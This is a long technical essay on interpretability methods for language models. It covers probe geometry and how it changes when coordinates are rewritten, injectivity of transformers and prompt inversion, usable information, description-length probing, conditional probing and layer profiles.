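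An axis can be meaningful only if a further constraint determines it. Separate training runs of Limisiewicz and Mareček's rotate-and-rescale probe would each find their own rotation, so their axes would be unrelated. The researchers therefore trained several tasks together to share one rotation, with separate rescaling factors for each task. The tasks covered parse trees, the hypernym tree of the dictionary database WordNet, word positions and random trees.

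When all the tasks shared one rotation, the correlation for parse-tree distances fell only slightly, from 0.842 to 0.832. Rescaling BERT's original axes without rotating them gave a correlation of only 0.513, so those axes don't line up well with syntax. At layer 16, the shared probe used 126 axes for parse-tree distances and 131 for WordNet distances, with none in common.

Different constraints produce different axes. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses independent component analysis, which finds axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible. The cosine between two vectors is then a sum of contributions, one per axis, and each contribution can represent one way the items are alike.

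### Rewriting the model

The activations' own coordinates are also partly a matter of choice. Suppose the model's next step multiplies h by a matrix W. Take any invertible matrix A, store Ah in place of h, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The next step computes

WA⁻¹Ah = Wh,

so the model behaves exactly as before.

Let A = diag(0.1, 10), which divides the first coordinate by ten and multiplies the second by ten. In the three-text example, P moves from (10, 1) to (1, 10) and Q from (−10, 1) to (−1, 10). Their raw cosine changes from −0.98 to +0.98, while the cosine between P and R changes from +0.98 to −0.98. Raw cosine gives the wrong result for both pairs in the original model and the right result in the rewritten one, although the two models compute the same thing.

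In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved a result of this kind for a simple recommender system that predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a learned user vector and a learned item vector. Stretching a coordinate of every user vector and shrinking the same coordinate of every item vector by the same factor doesn't change the predictions. One common training objective doesn't determine the amount of stretching. In the full-rank case, one permitted choice gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

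A second objective, which penalises the two sets of vectors separately, does determine the stretching. It is still unclear whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear models.

#### What a trained probe absorbs

A linear similarity probe can avoid the problem. If B works on the original activations, BA⁻¹ works on the rewritten ones, because

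BA⁻¹(Ah − Ah′) = B(h − h′).

In the example, B = (0 1) becomes (0 0.1), and the squared distance between P and R is still 4. The same holds if the rank of B is limited, because BA⁻¹ has the same rank as B.

However, the scale of the learned space comes from the labels. Multiplying every squared-distance target by nine triples the best B. The labels also determine how much B stretches one direction relative to another. It is a fact about the model that a single linear map puts held-out words at the right distances, and this remains true for any A, but a specific distance of 4 between two words depends on the labels. The semantic polar probe's labels don't even set an overall scale, because its distance loss uses only rankings.

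The probe adjusts for A only if the researcher retrains it. Leask and Al Moubayed found that some probes trained on a base model did badly on the fine-tuned version partly because fine-tuning had applied a simple transformation to part of the space. So a low score after fine-tuning does not necessarily mean the model has lost the information.

Penalties on the size of B also break the equivalence. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a penalty on squared weights stays the same under rotations but can change under a general A. In the original three-text example, the useful map (0 1) has a penalty of 1, and the map (0.1 0), which reads the irrelevant coordinate, has a penalty of 0.01. After the rewriting, they become (0 0.1) and (1 0), and the penalties swap. The penalty therefore favours the irrelevant coordinate in the original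 model and meaning in the rewritten one.

Gradient descent can introduce a similar bias without an explicit penalty, because large coordinates have a larger effect on its updates. The bias matters most when the training data leave B undetermined, as they do for the semantic polar probe.

A general change of coordinates A can also break the constraint that tasks share a rotation, because it may tilt two directions that were at right angles. The right angle between BERT's syntactic and lexical axes therefore depends on the coordinates, but the two sets of axes span no common direction under any such change.

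### Which rewritings does a transformer allow?

In most current models, each block normalises the activation before multiplying it by a matrix. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, which brings all activations to the same length. A general matrix A changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, and no fixed matrix applied after the division can undo that. The three texts don't show this problem because their length is √101 both before and after the change. A text at (10, 2) would go from length 10.2 to 20.0.

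Rotations don't change lengths, so they remain possible. For this reason, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* restricts its argument about equivalent models to rotations. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low numerical precision, rotates the activations between blocks without changing the output. *ARO* (2026) explains that the same rotation has to apply to the input embeddings, every layer and the output step, because every block adds its result to the same running activation. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this singles out one direction and rules out arbitrary rotations, although one can rewrite such a model in an equivalent RMSNorm form.

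These rewritings therefore preserve raw cosine between activations in the running stream, so it is less arbitrary there than the three-text argument implies. The argument applies in full elsewhere in the network. After the division, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which the next weight matrix can absorb. This makes diag(0.1, 10) a permitted change to a vector read just after that multiplication.

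Yao and colleagues give another example from attention, the step in which tokens draw on one another. The model computes a query vector q and a key vector k for each token, and uses the dot products between them. For any invertible Λ,

(Λq) · (Λ⁻ᵀk) = q · k,

so ordinary attention leaves the geometry of the keys almost entirely free. The position encoding in many current models narrows the choice of Λ but still allows unequal stretching. One memory-saving method, KeyDiff, discards tokens according to the cosines between their keys. Two models that normally give identical outputs could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method works, only that those cosines explain the computation.

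They also sort common measurements by the changes they survive:

| Changes to the activations | Measurements that survive |
|---|---|
| Any invertible A | Rank, the subspace that the activations span, whether subspaces intersect |
| Rotation and uniform rescaling | Cosine, nearest neighbours, directions of greatest variance |
| Rotation only | Length, distance, size of an edit |

One can object that training produced one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the network people actually use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they require anyone generalising beyond that network to show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs.

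### A few dimensions can dominate

Even where the architecture rules out arbitrary stretching, raw cosine can depend on dimensions that the model barely uses. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed to the average cosine between random tokens in four models. A single dimension accounted for 76% of the average in the last layer of GPT-2 and at least 99% in two layers of XLNet.

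Those dimensions also controlled which pairs looked similar. With a single dimension removed from layer 11 of BERT, cosines over the other 767 explained only 4.6% of the variation in the original cosines. But setting the dominant dimensions to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions. This mismatch between the dimensions' effect on cosines and their effect on predictions was milder in BERT. The dominant dimensions tended to respond to full stops and to the first position in the text.

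The best remedy was standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It brought cosines closer to human similarity ratings in nearly every layer. Timkey and van Schijndel found that after standardisation the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, although earlier work had suggested that the last layers lost information about word meaning. Word frequency is another source of error, besides dominant dimensions. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine on BERT understates the similarity of frequent words.

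Standardisation cancels any stretching of the original axes. A related method, whitening, gives every direction the same variance and so makes cosine independent of A altogether. Neither method can tell which direction matters, though. Adding S = (−10, −1) to the three-text example and standardising gives

P = (1, 1), Q = (−1, 1), R = (1, −1), S = (−1, −1).

The cosines between P and Q and between P and R are now both 0. The first coordinate no longer dominates, but identifying the second as the one that carries meaning takes further information, which for a similarity probe comes from the labels.

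### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues proposed choosing the geometry from how concepts vary instead of fitting it to similarity labels. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the mathematics. A language model scores each possible next token y by the dot product λ · γ(y), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is an output vector for that token. For any invertible A and any constant vector γ₀, define

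ℓ = A⁻ᵀλ and g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀).

The new score is ℓ · g(y) = λ · γ(y) − λ · γ₀. The subtracted term is the same for every token, so the probabilities stay the same even though the angles between output vectors change. The model's predictions alone therefore can't determine those angles.

The causal inner product fixes this freedom by requiring concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman, to be at right angles. It is useful partly because it connects reading a concept with changing it, a link that the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) emphasises. Without a chosen inner product, reading and changing a concept involve different kinds of vector. A shift v in the activations becomes Av after the rewriting, whereas a probe's weight vector w becomes A⁻ᵀw. Adding a probe's weights to an activation therefore implicitly assumes an inner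 product.

According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues object that unrelated directions in high dimensions are often nearly at right angles anyway, and that whitening can also produce near-right angles. Finding independent concepts at right angles is therefore weak evidence that the model learned them as separate concepts. Like whitening, the matrix M in a similarity probe defines a geometry, but M is learned from the researcher's labels.

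### Do models with the same predictions share a geometry?

If two models always assign the same probabilities, an invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's, provided that the activations and the output vectors vary in every dimension of the space (a diversity condition). *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, restates this known result. A linear similarity probe retrained on the second model can compensate for this map, so it can find the same structure in both models. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a related theorem, under which certain linear properties hold in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

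Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and nearly equal predictions do not guarantee that their activations are close to linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, can be arbitrarily small between two models' predictions while their activations remain far from any linear relation.

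A small invented case shows how. Four contexts w, x, y and z each predict their own token. The first model places them, in that order, at

(1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1),

and gives each token an output vector in the same direction as its context, with length 20. The second model swaps the positions of x and y, along with their output vectors. In both models, every context gives its own token a score of 20 and the others at most 0, so the probability of the right token exceeds 0.99999999. Yet w and x are at squared distance 2 in the first model and 4 in the second. No linear map relates the two arrangements, because w + y equals x + z in the first but not in the second.

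The divergence is tiny because it gives almost no weight to very unlikely tokens. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, based on variation in log-probabilities, and prove that a small distance limits how much the representations can differ. They found dissimilar representations among image classifiers that performed similarly well. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks produced more similar representations. They did not test language models in these experiments, so it is unclear how often the problem arises in those models.

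#### Which probes survive a change of coordinates?

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use the exact result to decide which probes to allow. They require that any invertible affine change (an invertible linear map plus a constant shift) turn each probe in a family into a member of the same family. The family must also be a finite-dimensional linear space, which limits its capacity. Apart from the family containing only the zero function, every scalar-valued family that meets both requirements consists of all polynomials up to some fixed degree.

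A linear classifier's score has degree 1 in the activation coordinates, while a squared distance ‖B(h − h′)‖² has degree 2 in the coordinates of the two activations. Lee and Kondor compared linear and quadratic probes on two hidden signs, each +1 or −1, mixed into 64 dimensions. When predicting whether the signs matched, the linear probe was right 50.1% of the time and the quadratic probe was always right.

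They also tested a quadratic probe under 20 random affine changes of coordinates. The probe reproduced its original scores almost to machine precision when they converted its weights to the new coordinates. A probe restricted to 50 coordinate products, chosen before the change, failed badly after it. Sparse probes can therefore seem to lose information when only the coordinates have changed.

The theorem doesn't show that every acceptable probe must be a polynomial. The non-linear distance of White and colleagues is also unaffected by any A, because B can compensate for A. The theorem doesn't cover this distance because such distances don't form a finite-dimensional linear space.

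Lee and Kondor also prove that approximate agreement in outputs forces approximate linear alignment. This is consistent with the earlier result if agreement means agreement in the raw scores. The four-context example does not meet that condition, because some scores differ by 20 although the probabilities are almost equal. The more serious limit is that the exact argument concerns only the final activations, and Lee and Kondor say that middle layers may follow other rules. Most of the structural probes discussed so far did best on middle layers, so the geometry they found need not recur in another model that makes the same predictions.

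### Why squared distance suits trees

The choice of formula also determines which structures a probe can represent. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each one link from the verb and two links from the other dependents. With ordinary straight-line distances, two dependents at distance 1 from the verb can be 2 apart only if they lie directly opposite each other across it. Three dependents can't all be opposite one another, so no space with straight-line distances can represent this tree exactly, however many dimensions it has.

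Squared distances remove the problem. Put the verb at the origin and the dependents at

e₁ = (1, 0, 0), e₂ = (0, 1, 0), e₃ = (0, 0, 1).

Each word linked directly to the verb is at squared distance 1 from the verb and 2 from the other words linked to it. An exact fit for 25 words takes 24 dimensions, because each of the 24 links between them needs its own direction.

Schoenberg's condition gives a general test, which Skrzypczyk (2026), in *Quadratic Embedding of Theta Graphs via Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, applies to graphs. Numbers d(i, j) can be squared distances between points exactly when

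Σ fᵢ fⱼ d(i, j) ≤ 0

for every choice of weights fᵢ that add up to zero, where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. For the verb, take a weight of −3, and for each dependent a weight of 1. With squared distances of 1 and 2, the sum is −18 + 12 = −6, as required. Ordinary distances of 1 and 2 would mean squared distances of 1 and 4, and the sum would be −18 + 24 = 6.

Graphs with loops can also pass. *Determining Finite Connected Graphs Along the Quadratic Embedding Constants of Paths* (2019) lists every simple cycle as fitting exactly. But Skrzypczyk's classification implies that two points joined by three separate two-step routes do not fit exactly. An example is two interchange stations connected by three metro lines, with one other station on each line between them. Weights of 3 for the interchanges and −2 for the other stations give a sum of 12.

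#### Family trees and metro maps

The semantic polar probe has an easier distance target because it only has to rank the distances. Squaring the distances doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't affect that score. Even the three-line metro map can be ranked perfectly in three dimensions, with every linked pair 1.53 apart and every other pair 2 apart. Flat space becomes a real restriction when the probe must also give each type of relation a fixed direction.

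Diego-Simón and colleagues give two reasons why family trees are hard to represent with such a code. First, the order of relations matters. A child's mother's father and father's mother are different people, but adding a "mother" step and a "father" step gives the same point in either order if each type of step has a fixed length. Second, one person can stand in the same relation to several others. In a perfect code, all of a mother's children would lie in one direction from her, and all of a father's children in another direction from him. These two lines meet in at most one point, so full siblings would be in the same place.

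On a metro map, fixed directions make each line straight. Suppose two lines cross at right angles and each link is one unit long. A journey of two stops to the interchange and two stops along the other line covers four links, but its endpoints are only 2.8 units apart. Two stations three stops apart on the same line are 3 units apart, so the probe ranks the three-stop journey as longer than the four-stop one. The fit is even worse when two lines meet at two interchanges, because two different straight lines can't cross twice.

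Parse trees have a milder form of this conflict. Fitting squared distances exactly requires a new direction for every link, but the syntactic polar probe is trained to point all links of one type the same way. Two consecutive unit links in the same direction put their endpoints at squared distance 4, although the tree distance is 2. The distance and angle losses therefore conflict wherever links of the same type follow one another, and some of the polar probe's errors on nested phrases could come from this rather than from the model.

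## If the input already contains the information, what does finding it in the activations show?

A language model computes its activations from the text alone, so any information a probe finds in them about a sentence's grammar or meaning must already have been in the sentence. This raises the question of what researchers learn by finding it in the activations.

### The data-processing argument

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* makes the objection precise. Let X be a text, A the model's activations for it, and T a property such as the parse tree. The mutual information I(T; X) is the number of bits by which seeing the text reduces uncertainty about the property. By the data-processing inequality, a computation can lose information but can't add any, so

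I(T; A) ≤ I(T; X).

Now suppose that different texts always have different activations. Then some function g, however complicated, turns the activations back into the text. Applying the inequality to g gives

I(T; X) = I(T; g(A)) ≤ I(T; A),

and the two amounts must be equal. The activations then contain exactly as much about the parse tree as the words do, whether the model is good or bad.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the extreme example of assigning a different whole number to every sentence. Those numbers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do, although nobody would call them a representation of grammar.

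This is a problem for the policy of always using the best available probe, because as the probe improves, its estimate approaches a quantity that depends only on the text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concludes that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the activations. It recommends studying how easy the information is to extract, but doesn't offer a way to measure this.

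The paper's own experiments show that real probes can miss much of the available information. An activation from BERT should contain at least as much information as a fixed vector for the same word, since the activation identifies the word. But neural probes trained to predict parts of speech in eleven languages did better with BERT than with the fixed vectors in only five. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and only 0.23 with the fixed vectors. The paper attributes such results to limited training data. Probes for the type of link between two words did better with BERT in every language. The largest gain was in English, where BERT removed 0.55 more bits of uncertainty than the fixed vectors did, out of 4.48.

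### Can two texts have the same activation?

The paper assumes that BERT is one-to-one, or injective. It argues that there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences would be infinitely unlikely to get exactly the same vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar claim for decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

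The theorem covers networks with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and components that are all real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. If the starting weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1, any two different prompts have different final activations at their last token. This remains true after any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

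The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of making the activations coincide. A gradient-descent step can't map a region of weights with volume onto a set with none, so the result still holds after training.

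Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in real models. They compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. They then took ten prompts with very similar activations and added every possible next token to each. This gave about 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, and again they found no collisions.

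Their algorithm SIPIT recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that activation. It keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position. Recovering a prompt from the last activation alone should be possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

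#### Limits of the theorem

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. An activation of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token, so the possible prompts outnumber the possible activations beyond about 3,900 tokens. Some long prompts must therefore have exactly the same last activation. But nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and two meaningful texts may never share one in practice.

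Nikolaou and colleagues mention other exceptions, such as two tokens with identical input vectors. The theorem applies to training with ordinary gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with adaptive variants such as Adam. It also doesn't cover BERT, which draws on later words as well as earlier ones.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a model is "invertible" only if its inputs are restricted, for example to real prompts. Several transformer components can map different vectors to the same output, so the model isn't invertible for arbitrary input vectors. Similarly, squaring is one-to-one on 1, 2 and 3 but not on all numbers. A search among arbitrary inputs for one that gives nearly the same output may return something that looks nothing like the original.

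#### What injectivity means for probes

The theorem holds for random starting weights as well as trained ones. The activations of an untrained Llama network therefore contain all the information about a family tree described in its input, at least in exact arithmetic. But the semantic polar probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues scored close to zero on the untrained network and far higher on the trained one, so training must have changed something other than whether the information was present.

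According to Nikolaou and colleagues, missing information can't explain a probe's failure. By the same reasoning, a probe's success is not evidence that the information is present, because its presence was already guaranteed. The guarantee covers only what the text determines and, at a given token of a decoder, only the text up to that token. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the activation for "chef" can't contain information about the rest of the sentence beyond what "The chef" makes predictable.

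*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports a failure of this kind. The test was whether a low-rank probe could read, from a model's activations, where a path the model had not chosen would have led. The probe got 2.0% of 293 test pairs right, while a baseline given the text and the model's choice got 19.5%. Because the text determined the answer, the result is weak evidence about what the activations contained. It shows only that this probe could extract less from them than a simpler method could extract from the text.

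### Information for a particular reader

A better question is how easily a stated reader can recover the property, and the answer can change from layer to layer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that depends on the reader. Let V be a set of functions, each of which turns an activation into probabilities for the possible values of T. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the expected loss of the best function in the set:

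H_V(T | A) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(T | A).

Let H_V(T) be the same quantity when the reader sees no activation. The usable information is

I_V(A → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | A).

The set V must allow the reader to ignore the activation, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every function, the definition gives ordinary mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) therefore describes usable information as an observer-relative generalisation of Shannon's measure. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R² for a given target. The R² values that Shai and colleagues report for linear maps onto belief states are measures of this kind.

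Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does. But a reader limited to ordinary language processing gets almost nothing from it:

I_V(decrypted message → T) > I_V(encrypted message → T) ≈ 0.

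This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which assumes an unrestricted reader. Such a reader can decrypt the message and classify it in a single function. For a restricted reader, V may contain the classifier but not the function that decrypts and then classifies, so decrypting the message beforehand makes a difference. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features, which create no new information but can make existing information more usable.

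Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the flexibility of V. A linear reader with plenty of data is therefore a safer choice than a large network with little data. However, the definition refers to the best function in V, which training may not find. For example, White and colleagues' linear probe recovered fewer parse-tree links than another linear map would have, so its score understated what a linear reader could do.

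The definition extends to similarity probes if the reader takes a pair of activations, h and h′, and predicts the target distance as c + ‖B(h − h′)‖², where c is a constant. The definition requires that the reader be able to ignore the pair, and it can do so by setting B to zero, which makes the prediction c for every pair.

### A label that no linear map can read

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The label is their product:

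| Activation | Label |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 |

The activation determines the label, so it contains the full 1 bit of information about it. A linear classifier computes a score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b, where a higher score means that +1 is more likely. The two points labeled +1 have an average score of b, and so do the two labeled −1, whatever the weights. Because the loss −log₂ p is a convex function of the score, the average loss is at least 1 bit. The classifier reaches this minimum by giving each label a probability of one half at every point. The information usable by a linear classifier is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

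Accuracy would give a different impression. A classifier that answers +1 only when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1 gets three of the four points right. Its one mistake would add at least as much log loss as the three correct answers remove, however confident it is.

A linear similarity probe does no better. Let M = BᵀB have diagonal entries a and b and off-diagonal entry c. The squared distances after the transformation are:

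| Pair of activations | Labels | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | Same | 4(a + b + 2c) |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | Same | 4(a + b − 2c) |
| Two pairs that differ only in h₁ | Different | 4a each |
| Two pairs that differ only in h₂ | Different | 4b each |

The average distance is 4(a + b) for pairs with the same label and 2(a + b) for pairs with different labels. For any nonzero B, same-label pairs are therefore twice as far apart on average, although the probe is trained to place them closer together. If many texts share each activation and the researcher draws pairs at random, half of the same-label pairs are at distance zero and the two averages are equal. In both cases, with a target of 0 for the same label and 4 for different labels, the best B is zero and so the usable information is zero.

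Now let one layer of the model add the product as a third coordinate, so that (1, −1) becomes (1, −1, −1). A neural layer can compute it with two simple units, because

h₁h₂ = |h₁ + h₂| − 1 = max(0, h₁ + h₂) + max(0, −h₁ − h₂) − 1.

A linear classifier can now read the label from the third coordinate, with loss arbitrarily close to zero. The map B = (0 0 1) puts same-label pairs at distance 0 and different-label pairs at squared distance 4. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the information usable by a linear classifier has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

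In a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello, Li and colleagues (2023) needed a non-linear probe to read whether each piece was black or white. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked when the labels were "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it was. If black and "mine" are coded as +1, and white and "theirs" as −1, a piece's colour is the product of the current player's colour and the piece's "mine" or "theirs" label. A linear probe for the piece's colour can therefore fail even when linear probes can read both of those factors.

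#### Can one avoid choosing a reader?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, regard the dependence on a probe as a defect. They point out that a probe's loss can violate the data-processing inequality and depends on how complex the target is. They prefer mutual information, which doesn't change under invertible transformations of the activations. To estimate it, they train a network to compress groups of activations into a small set of codes, then count how often pairs of codes occur together.

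But because mutual information stays the same under every invertible rewriting, it also can't reflect the third coordinate in the example. If a network is one-to-one, the raw activations of all its layers share as much information as possible, so comparing layers would reveal nothing. The compression makes the comparison informative because it keeps some distinctions and drops others. Choosing a compression is therefore much like choosing a reader, except that the compression doesn't use labels for a target property. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that the compression loses information, and compare only relative values within the same analysis.

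### Counting the effort

Usable information depends on how well the best function in V predicts, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that function. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* uses a measure that also accounts for the effort needed to find it. In this setup, a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender must send so that the receiver knows every label.

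In the online version, both sides agree in advance on a type of probe and a way of training it. The sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels without using the activations, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both sides train a probe on that block. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, and a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue in the same way. The total is

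t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label),

where the sum runs over all labels after the first block. A label with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. If the probe picks up the rule from a few examples, most labels are cheap.

In the other version, the message also includes a description of the probe's weights, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the two versions as the standard ways to compute code lengths for neural networks.

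On ELMo's word vectors, before the model adds any context, a neural probe was 93.7% accurate on real parts of speech and 96.3% accurate on random tags that were fixed for each word. The real tags still took fewer bits to transmit, 163,000 compared with 267,000, including the bits needed to transmit the probe. The online version gave 173,000 and 302,000. Accuracy and description length therefore give opposite rankings of how well the vectors encode the two sets of tags. When the researchers repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

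The mutual information between activations and labels limits how many bits a code can save on average, but doesn't guarantee that saving. If the probe's input were a different arbitrary number for every sentence, the probe would have to learn each sentence separately, and the code would save almost nothing on new sentences. The description length still depends on the type of probe, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, because someone has to choose which type the two sides will train.

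### Information beyond the word itself

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can also hide information. Suppose an activation records only whether a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, is used as its less common part of speech, and not which word it is. A probe on this activation would identify few parts of speech, and a probe on a fixed word vector would score much higher. The difference would be negative, even though the activation contains exactly the information the word vector lacks.

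Conditional probing solves this by giving the word vector to both probes. One probe receives the word vector A₀ together with the activation A, and the other receives A₀ with zeros in place of the activation. The difference in their losses estimates

I_V(A → T | A₀) = H_V(T | A₀) − H_V(T | A₀, A).

This is the usable information the activation adds for someone who already knows the word. It would also help with the Turkish result, because a probe that receives both vectors can ignore BERT's vector and so, with enough training data, can't do worse than a probe that receives only the fixed one.

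Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo, using linear probes for parts of speech. Ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, which suggested that the model loses grammatical information between them. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word vectors already supplied. This partly supports the explanation Hewitt and Liang suggested after finding higher selectivity in the second layer.

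In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT, the part-of-speech information beyond what the word vectors contain also persisted into deeper layers than the ordinary subtraction had indicated. For named entities and sentiment, the choice of method did not change the pattern across layers.

Researchers could make the same comparison with a structural probe by training B once on the word vector joined to the activation and once on the word vector joined to zeros. The difference between the two results would measure how much the model's processing of context adds to the distances B can recover from the words alone.

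### The probe, any function, and the next layer

The product example also shows why none of these measures establishes what the model itself can read. The table shows how much information about the label each of four readers would obtain before and after the model adds the third coordinate.

| Reader | From (h₁, h₂) | From (h₁, h₂, h₁h₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Any function | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A linear probe trained on the label | 0 bits | 1 bit |
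| A next layer that computes \|h₁ + h₂\| | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A next layer that computes only h₁ | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An unrestricted function can do things that no layer of the model does. SIPIT, for example, recovers a prompt by repeatedly running the model on different tokens. A linear probe is far more limited, but it has an advantage over the next layer because the researcher trains it on labels for the property being studied. The next layer's weights were learned by training the model to predict tokens and stay fixed while the researcher tries out probes.

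The linear probe's accuracy can therefore understate or overstate how much of the label information the next layer uses. The probe finds nothing in the two-coordinate activation, although a next layer that computes |h₁ + h₂| recovers the label perfectly. With the three-coordinate activation, the probe succeeds completely even if the next layer computes only h₁ and discards the product. Researchers have to test a real model's later layers to find out which kind of next layer it has.

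## Does the probe show where the information is?

A probe reads activations from one layer, at certain tokens and along certain directions. If it succeeds, those activations are enough to recover the information. A researcher who claims that the information is located there also has to show that it can't be recovered elsewhere. Most probing studies test only part of this.

### Layers

Researchers make a layer profile by training a separate probe on each layer with the same data and plotting the held-out scores against depth. The highest point can depend on the measure, so it isn't necessarily the layer where the model handles the property. In Hewitt and Manning's results for BERT-large, layer 15 gave the most correct links and layer 16 gave the best rank correlation.

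A probe may also score highest at a layer that neither computes nor uses the property. Suppose layer 5 adds a word's meaning to a coordinate that already contains information about topic. Layer 8 uses the meaning despite the interference, and layer 12 subtracts the topic. A linear probe for meaning would score highest at layer 12, after the model has already computed and used the meaning. Because each layer adds its result to the activation it receives, information can also stay readable long after the last layer that uses it.

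Many profiles have no clear peak. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained linear classification probes to distinguish synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms, hyponyms and unrelated words. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy for antonyms was 98% at the best layer and 91% averaged over all layers. Across their three models, the confidence intervals for the peak layer were wide, and the relations did not peak in a consistent order.

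They also computed a centre of mass for each profile,

Σ ℓ · a(ℓ) / Σ a(ℓ),

where a(ℓ) is the accuracy at layer ℓ. It fell near the middle of the network for every relation and model. That is weak evidence that the middle layers matter most, because a flat profile gives the same result. Even if accuracy in a 32-layer model were 60% throughout the first half and 80% throughout the second, the centre of mass would be only 54% of the way up.

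#### Following the gains instead of the peak

*Derivational Probing* (2025) measures where a structural probe's score improves. For each layer ℓ, it trains the probe on a weighted average of the activations from layer 0 up to ℓ, and it learns the weights along with B. The probe can give a new layer almost no weight, so adding layers should rarely lower the score. If S(ℓ) is the share of parse-tree links the probe finds, the expected layer is

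E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / (S(L) − S(0)),

where L is the last layer. For example, if the probe finds 40%, 60%, 80% and 80% of the links at layers 0 to 3, the gains are 20, 20 and 0 points, and the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 20)/40 = 1.5.

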